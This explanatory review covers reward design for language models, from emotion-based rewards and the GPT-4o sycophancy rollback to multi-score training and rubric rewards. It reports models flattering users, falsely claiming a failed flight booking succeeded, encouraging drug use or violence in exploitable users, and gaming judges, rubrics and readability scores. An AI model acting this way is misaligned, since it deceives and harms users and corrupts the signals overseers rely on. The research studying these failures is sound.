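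The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such situations. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

Training worked less well with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. The best model's score fell to 66.4, and a version that didn't reason before replying scored 19.8. Models trained with the easier user did better even when tested on the harder one. A model that rarely gets a good reaction early in training has little to learn from, which is also the problem with using a minimum as the reward.

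Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through set reasoning steps, and they argue that this and a wide range of simulated users reduce reward hacking. The steps make it possible to check how a score was produced, but not whether a person would feel better. The main test was not an independent check, because it used the same kind of simulator, run by the same language model. Wang and colleagues found that high scores didn't depend on long replies, which rules out one shortcut. The trained models also praised users much more often. Wang and colleagues see this as part of a shift towards real empathy, but a model that had learned to flatter the simulator would also praise users more.

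*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses appraisal theory to split the reward into five parts. Before replying, the model can write out the facts, the user's needs, how the user appraises the situation, the resulting emotion and a strategy for the reply. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for factual reliability, good reasoning, a plausible prediction of the user's reaction and improvement in the user's predicted mood, along with a penalty for reasoning too long about simple questions.

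In simulated conversations about everyday emotional troubles, the share that ended satisfactorily rose from 88.7% for the original model to 92.1% after training. In conversations about academic peer review, it rose from 83.4% to 96.2%. A model trained with the RLVER method scored 91.1% on the everyday conversations and 86.6% on the peer review ones. Factual accuracy on medical questions fell from 87.5% to 76.1% when the model was trained on examples to write out appraisals, then rose to 91.9% after reinforcement learning.

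The recovery suggests that a reward for accuracy can stop a model from sacrificing factual accuracy for users' feelings. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without that reward, so they cannot tell how much it contributed. When they removed the appraisal structure, success on everyday troubles fell to 86.4%. This is evidence for reasoning about appraisals, not for rewarding each one separately. Language models played the users and judged most of the results. In a small blinded check within the team, EmoLLM usually ranked first of three systems, but one of the others was the untrained model and neither had been trained with emotional rewards.

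### Four kinds of response from parents

Parents give children several kinds of feedback at once. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested four of them separately. They trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then used transcripts of real conversations to build reward models that predicted how a caregiver would respond to a child's sentence. The table shows how much, in percentage points, each reward changed the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical.

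| What the caregiver does | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Shows understanding or asks for clarification | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Responds with warmth or excitement | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The emotional reward made grammar slightly worse, though it also led to longer sentences. That makes sense if parents are delighted more by what a child says than by how the child says it. A parent may well be charmed by "doggy goed home", so a learner that used the parent's delight to judge grammar would pick up mistakes.

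Averaging the four signals would therefore mix helpful with harmful feedback. Keeping them separate would help only if the learner used each one for the right purpose. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on all four, so their experiment doesn't test this.

They tested generalisation by checking whether the models gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. None of the four rewards produced a reliable improvement, although an artificial reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did. Caregiver feedback changed which sentences the models produced but did not clearly improve their knowledge of grammar.

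### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up often records how a reply made someone feel, though it is not itself an emotion.

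The new signal was useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but with weights of 0.6 for the main signal and 0.4 for the users' signal, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

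The extra channel therefore probably made the model's values worse, even though the old one remained. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and its other tests did not detect the problem. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had trained on, so it was bound to favour a model that was good at earning thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the experts.

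OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version. It added tests for flattery to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the ratings were good. In effect, this replaces a weighted judgement with a veto, although the veto applies to whole releases and not to individual replies during training. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

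### Learning to produce feelings

Jaques and colleagues hoped that an AI motivated by people's satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. The main objection is that a system rewarded for a feeling learns to produce it by whatever means works best. A robot could avoid making a visitor wince by taking a corner slowly, but it could also do so by approaching from behind, where the visitor can't see it.

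This argument predates the experiments. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that more advanced machines should be built with human happiness as their reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called this absurd, arguing that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face.

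Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that examples of smiles and frowns don't settle what counts as a smile in cases the examples don't cover. More importantly, even a perfect smile detector would not solve the problem, because a powerful machine could force real human faces into permanent smiles. While the machine was still weak, it would seem to work well, because it could only make people smile by pleasing them.

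Hibbard later made long-term life satisfaction the goal, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he conceded that this was also flawed, because the machine would get the most reward by changing people to be easier to satisfy.

Chatbots trained on user reactions can learn harmful ways to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

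In one set of tests, only 2% of the simulated users would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and treated everyone else properly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people are, but it does show that a small minority could be enough for a model to learn to manipulate.

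Measuring more of the traveller's emotions would not have exposed the false booking, because every reading would have come from the same deceived person. A traveller who believes the flight is booked feels relieved, grateful and trusting, so one lie raises all three readings.

### Misread faces

Even without manipulation, a decoder can reward the wrong thing. People often smile when they are frustrated. In the sketching study, some smiled at the idea of a computer drawing, or at their own faces on the webcam, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. As people saw more sketches, they also showed more signs of sadness and fewer of concentration. A program that didn't correct for this might score its later drawings lower.

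People also differ in how their faces show emotion. Jaques and colleagues measured each expression against the person's own average, because some faces look sad at rest. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work badly for groups that are rare in its training data, and suggest training it for individual users. Without such training, the tea robot could carry hot tea closer to a stoical grandfather who never winces than to anyone else in the house. Personal training would help him, but it would also teach the robot how to please him in particular.

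Someone who knows that a robot learns from facial expressions can manipulate what it learns by exaggerating their reactions. Cui and colleagues give the example of people training a hospital robot to get in everyone's way. Companies could also secretly record people's reactions to make political messages or advertisements more persuasive.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the system should consider the long-term effects of its actions. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, part of a mailing-list argument with Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2003) stressed that an intelligent machine would predict these effects. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar aim. This should help with the false booking, since the traveller will be furious at the airport. It does not help with a system that slowly makes people dependent on it and content to be so, the flaw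 Hibbard later acknowledged.

Another option is to add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. The airline's records would show that no booking existed, and a veto based on them would keep the lie from earning any reward. Such records rarely exist for a conversation about grief or drugs. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which is a veto of a kind. This reduced the problem in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filtering model let through. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, and it made the models look better on safety tests than they were.

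Designers can also collect the reactions before the machine starts learning, as McDuff and Kapoor did. Their car had no passenger to manipulate, but it could still exploit errors in the network that predicted the pulse, for example by seeking out dangerous places where the network predicted a calm pulse.

The most promising answer is to treat a reaction as evidence about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. Cui and colleagues' taxi did this in the live test. It used people's faces to infer which objects were valuable, then pursued those objects rather than smiles. A tea robot built this way would take a visitor's wince as evidence that near-scalds are bad. It would still expect a near-scald to be bad if it approached from behind, where it couldn't see the wince.

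This works only if the right explanation is among those the robot can consider. The taxi had to rank three kinds of object, so there were only six possible rankings, one of which was correct. A household robot would need a far longer list of things that people might care about. If its designers left out the visitor's privacy, for instance, the robot would have to attribute every look of discomfort to the tea.

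## Language models trained on several separate scores

Researchers can use the same model and data to compare several ways of combining separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, brevity and safety. These scores are not emotions, but experiments on emotional agents have rarely included such comparisons.

### Where the scores merge

A developer can keep the qualities separate or combine them at four points. The people or programs that judge an answer can give one overall rating or rate each quality. The developer can train a single reward model or one for each quality. The training update can use the total of the scores or handle each score separately. Once the model is in use, the balance between the qualities can be fixed or adjustable.

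Keeping scores separate until the training update can have no effect on what the model learns. Most methods make an answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. If an answer has an advantage of +2 for accuracy and −0.5 for brevity, the two updates add up to the same change as one update of +1.5. Separate scores matter only if the developer changes them before adding them, such as by rescaling them, applying a veto or adjusting their weights during training. Nearly all current methods do one of these things and then combine the scores into a single number for each answer.

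### Marking the faulty sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to separately mark three kinds of error in a model's answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information.

They then trained a reward model for each kind. The language model received +1 or −1 for relevance after each part of a sentence and +1 or −1 for accuracy after each sentence. Relevance had a weight of 0.3 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. A short sentence that was relevant but false therefore scored 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a relevant and true one scored 0.8. The model also received a score for completeness at the end of the answer.

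The same workers also chose between pairs of answers, which took about as long as marking errors, and a second model learned from those choices. In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, the model trained on marked errors made fewer mistakes and left out less. People preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the second model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The lead is small, but the second model had been trained on this kind of overall preference.

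People also seem to give more reliable data when they judge one quality at a time. The reward model for completeness agreed with people's comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference.

The marks showed both what was wrong and where, so the two kinds of feedback in this comparison did not contain the same information. Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggests that showing where the problem is helps a lot on its own. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic language, which was the only quality scored. One version received a score for the whole text, and another received the change in toxicity after each sentence. Those changes add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, yet the second version reached a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the first.

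The benefit of separate scores was clearest when the researchers removed one. Without the relevance score, the average answer grew from 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 179, because the model copied text from its sources. Without the accuracy score, it answered more directly but made things up. Each score therefore limited how far the model could game the others, even though they were combined in an ordinary weighted sum. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the study doesn't show whether the model would behave as well on other tasks.

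### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Instead of choosing weights, the developer sets a limit d:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ d

During training, each answer's score is its helpfulness minus λ times its harm score. The multiplier λ rises while the average harm score is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose a detailed but risky answer has a helpfulness of 8 and a harm score of 3, and a cautious one has 5 and 0. The cautious answer always scores 5, while the risky one scores 6.5 when λ is 0.5 and 2 when λ is 2. Each answer still gets one number, but the developer decides how much harm is acceptable and training adjusts λ to fit that limit.

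*BeaverTails* (2023) describes an early run of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of the full method, people judged about 2% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53%. The adjustable λ also did better than a range of fixed values, and the comparison was fair because both versions used the same two scores. The test prompts were new but asked for the same kinds of thing as the training prompts.

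The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for harmful ones, just as the tea robot's idle days could make up for its reckless ones. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that weighted sums let a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. They call for hard constraints, which a limit on average cost does not provide.

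Later methods address some of these problems. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model generates text, so a developer can change the balance without retraining.

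### Holding a score at its best level

Also in 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop training from pushing proxy rewards too far. They first trained models to maximise the proxies and used a trusted measure of quality to find the level of each proxy at which quality peaked. They then trained a model to bring each proxy to that level and no further, while staying close to its original behaviour.

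For example, a chatbot's replies might improve until their similarity to human replies reaches 0.4, then get worse as the chatbot learns to copy stock phrases. The constraint reduces the weight on similarity as similarity approaches 0.4. Similarity then works like food in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, where an animal gains nothing by going past its set point. The best level for one proxy also depended on the others, because the proxies were correlated.

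The method needs the trusted measure to find those levels, and a developer who could apply that measure easily would need proxies less. The method also gave the constrained model information that an ordinary learner lacked, and the tests covered only one dialogue task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the same idea to a single reward model, so stopping at a set point does not require several scores.

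### Rescaling before or after adding

Developers who use GRPO with more than one reward usually add up each answer's rewards and then rescale the totals within the group of answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding before rescaling erases differences between answers.

Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for having the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the rescaled scores are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which again gives −0.71 and +0.71. An answer that is correct and has the right format therefore gets no more credit than one that meets only one of these criteria.

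GDPO rescales each reward and then adds the results. An answer that scores higher on both rewards gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while one that scores higher only on format gets 0.71. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the size of the updates steady and preserves this difference.

The order can also separate answers that GRPO treats as equal. In the next example, the model has written four answers.

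| Answer | Correct | Right format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Only one answer is correct, so correctness has a smaller standard deviation than format, and dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives correctness more weight. Within each group, GDPO is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how much each one varies, so good format can still make up for a wrong answer.

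GDPO also still loses some differences between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero values. This is true of each reward separately, but the values cancel out when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

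Both methods received identical rewards in the experiments, so neither had more information than the other. On a software tool-use task, GDPO raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. In mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

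| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GRPO lost accuracy as it made the answers shorter, and GDPO mostly avoided this loss. With larger models, the two methods sometimes performed equally well. The test problems were not in the training data but were the same kind of task.

Like Li and colleagues with their veto, Liu and colleagues found that changing a weight is an unreliable way to set priorities. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better, raising the model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

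Researchers have since used GDPO to train systems that improve prompts for image generators, as in *APE* (2026), and systems that search for information, as in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

### A translator that stopped translating

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed rescaling each reward separately to handle rewards on different scales, but without GDPO's final step across the batch. If two rewards are independent, each one's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by the total's. For standard deviations of 5 and 1, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. Training then mostly follows the reward that varies more, whichever matters more to the developer. After separate rescaling, both correlations are 0.71.

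The MO-GRPO paper describes training small models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to earn a near-perfect Japanese readability score by writing simple English. In the Chinese task, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% under MO-GRPO. A language model that was not used in training preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's only 33.2% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's 71.7% of the time.

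This is one of the few experiments in which a way of handling several scores prevented reward hacking, with an independent check and the same rewards for both methods. But a better single score worked almost as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output dropped to 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, rescaling the two rewards once, before training, also prevented the hacking. They conclude that having a reasonable scale for each reward is what matters. However, setting that scale in advance takes extra work and can make training unstable when different kinds of text have different statistics.

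MO-GRPO also gives every reward equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues admit is a poor choice when one reward measures safety and the other measures style. They tested the translation models on texts from a later year, but not on a different task.

### Accuracy falls as answers get shorter

Rescaling scores does not remove real conflicts between qualities. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of training on several scores, including weighted sums, constraints like the one in *Safe RLHF*, and methods that combine the updates for each score instead of the scores. It did not test GDPO. The experiments trained small models to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

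Lu and Jiang call it interference when one score falls well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the score that fell. A model trained on accuracy alone ended with 53.5% of its answers correct, while the same model trained on a weighted sum of all three scores ended with 35.9%, about a third lower.

Training failed in a similar way on other tasks. A model trained to write summaries that were both faithful and complete shortened them from 44 tokens to about 4. Summaries that short contain hardly anything that could be false, so their faithfulness score rose while their coverage of the article fell sharply.

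To explain this, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for a small training step:

change in a score ≈ step size × covariance between that score and the total

The covariance is positive when answers with a higher total also tend to do better on the score in question. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but long and unclear, so they score 1 for accuracy and 0 for both brevity and clarity. The other half are wrong but short and clear, so they score 0 for accuracy and 1 for both brevity and clarity. The totals are 1 and 2, and the covariance of accuracy with the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 2) = −0.25. Training on the total therefore lowers accuracy. If accuracy counts three times as much, the totals become 3 and 2, the covariance becomes +0.25, and accuracy rises.

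Their remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance between each reward and the training update. If the covariance drops below a target, COVER raises the weight on that reward, and it never lowers a weight. With the highest target tested, final accuracy in mathematics rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy was still well below that of the model trained on accuracy alone. By the end of training, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so a higher fixed weight on accuracy might have achieved much of the same gain.

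COVER did not prevent the collapse of the summaries, and the covariance rule does not fully explain the failures. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang note that the rule predicts only the next training step, not the final outcome. Results also depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and most other methods improved all three scores together.

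COVER and the nine other methods all used the same rewards, so differences in their results came from how they combined the scores. The tests used held-out parts of the training datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave on new tasks.

### Learning from written criticism

A developer can also leave the judgment in words. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a score of 0.8, though they call for different corrections. The tea robot's owner had the same problem with the four trips that all scored 6. Their method works as follows:

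1. The model answers a question, and a second language model, GPT-5-nano, writes a short criticism of the answer.
2. The criticism goes in front of the question, and the first model trains to reproduce the answer that received it. It learns which kinds of answer attract which kinds of criticism.
3. The researchers then put praise in front of new questions, such as a statement that the answer is correct and clear. The model writes the kind of answer that would earn this praise.
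4. GPT-5-nano criticises the new answers, and the training continues on those.

In the ideal case, the probability of an answer given some praise is proportional to

original probability of the answer × probability that the answer earns the praise.

If two answers start out equally likely, and the first would earn the praise 80% of the time and the second 20%, the model should write the first 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that this policy also maximizes a scalar reward, the logarithm of the probability of praise, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A single number can therefore describe the goal of this training, even though the training never calculates it.

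GPT-5-nano also gave each answer a score, and Luo and colleagues trained a second model on those scores with GRPO, so both models had the same information to learn from. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model trained on criticism got 38.7% right and the GRPO model 38.4%. On a test of following instructions, which neither model had trained on, they scored 39.0% and 38.5%. Criticism worked about as well as scores on these tests, but the results don't show that criticism teaches better values.

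Luo and colleagues' model matched GRPO's accuracy while earning lower scores from GPT-5-nano, which they see as a sign of less reward hacking. But the GRPO model's higher scores did not come with lower accuracy, so it showed no clear reward hacking. Luo and colleagues also used scores in a small part of their own method, to decide which comments counted as praise.

The method created its own runaway feedback loop. When the praise placed before the question mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano called them concise, and further training made them shorter still. The researchers had to remove comments about length. Evidently, a model can drift towards a quality that is easy to produce even without a scalar reward for it.

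Unlike ordinary training, this method lets users choose the feedback when they use the model. The model solved 68.5% of the problems in one mathematics test when praise was placed before the question, but only 17.1% when harsh criticism was placed there, because it had learned to write answers that match the feedback. A comment that mentioned code made it include code in 74.3% of its answers.

More recent methods use criticism to produce better answers for the model to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model reads feedback on its attempt, such as an error message from a program, and predicts what it should have written. It then trains to make the same predictions without the feedback. The method needs no separate reward model, and on difficult problems it found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

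Other methods have moved back towards scalar reward. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains a model to give its corrected answer on the first attempt, but uses an estimate of the reward to set how much the model learns from each correction. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), criticism helps the model write better answers, and GRPO then trains the model on the scores of those answers.

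Written feedback can cover any quality a critic thinks to mention, including one nobody listed in advance. But a model that learns to act on criticism may also act on bad criticism, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. A critic with a grudge, or a hidden instruction in a web page the model reads, could steer the model much more precisely than a low score could. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues add that no theory yet establishes when detailed feedback is worth the extra resources it requires.

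## Gaming of checklist rewards in language models

Most experiments on separate scores used two or three rewards. Developers also train models on rubrics with dozens of criteria, which is a stronger test of whether extra dimensions make a reward harder to game.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* blames reward hacking largely on compressing many qualities into one score. A flawed checker may give a valid proof and a made-up one the same mark, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey argues that scoring several qualities, or writing the criteria out as a rubric, would leave fewer loopholes.

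In the usual method, a language model acts as the judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, using 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points and describing whiplash earns 7. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said, earns 8. An answer that did only these three things would score 25/233, or about 0.11.

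### Credit that better judges reject

A rubric reward can fail because the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models checked the marks but played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated

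exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

If ten criteria of equal weight newly earn credit and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two members reject does not count toward the rate, so the true rate of wrong credits is probably higher.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

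Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. But training reinforces whatever the judge credits, including what it credits by mistake, so these mistakes made up a growing share of what the model learned. Models two and four times the size showed the same rise in medicine. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model with the weak judge did best at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model with the strong judge kept improving.

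In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, the judge accepted a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

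Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known flaw by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a fixed format. They kept everything else the same. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

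The model exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On one set of tasks, it began to exploit particular words at about step 116 and self-praise only at about step 478. The experiment shows that a flaw in the judge can be enough to spoil a rubric reward. Longer rubrics would not have removed this flaw, because the bonus did not come from any of the criteria. The bonus of 0.5 was large, so the experiment does not show how much harm subtler biases do.

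### More complete and worse

Using a strong judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when applying the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

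Their explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for containing things. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the others fell slightly. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might be bloated or misleading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts the same pattern, because in it an optimiser reduces whatever its objective omits.

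The numbers fit this explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the rubrics, and they trained each version only once. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes more direct cases, in which a language model writing the rubric may omit an essential criterion or state it incompletely, so that a poor answer can earn full marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well on the criteria but violate their spirit.

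### Cheap points and the missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage measures how well its answers meet the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet a separate set of physicians' criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. To meet these, an answer must make the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

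Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges from different companies, shown the answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model. When they had a clear preference, one judge chose the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid distracting the user from an emergency referral with too many words.

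When a checklist reward adds up scores for separate criteria, easy criteria can make up for a missed vital one, as in the chest-pain example. A model that often misjudges whether the baby needs urgent care can therefore raise its reward more reliably by adding reminders to give fluids than by improving that judgment.

Before any training, the researchers confirmed the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points out of 100, which indicates how noisy the scoring was. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it.

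### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups. The car accident rubric has four: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer earns a group's weight, W, only if it meets every criterion in the group:

group score = s₁ × s₂ × …

reward = (W₁ × group score 1 + W₂ × group score 2 + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

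Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. If these are independent, the model meets all three, and so earns the group's weight, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2% of the time. Raising the third criterion from 20% to 30% increases this to 24.3%, while raising one of the easy criteria from 90% to 100% increases it only to 18%. Under a sum with equal weights, both improvements would raise the expected reward equally. Grouping therefore creates a stronger incentive to improve on the criterion the model usually misses.

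A language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on it. The description ends with a failure clause, which specifies something that voids the group regardless of the rest of the answer. For the car accident patient, presenting the situation as non-urgent voids the emergency group. When the researchers repeated their edits, ProRubric added only 2.2 points for naming an item and deducted 5.8 for the needless test.

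The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

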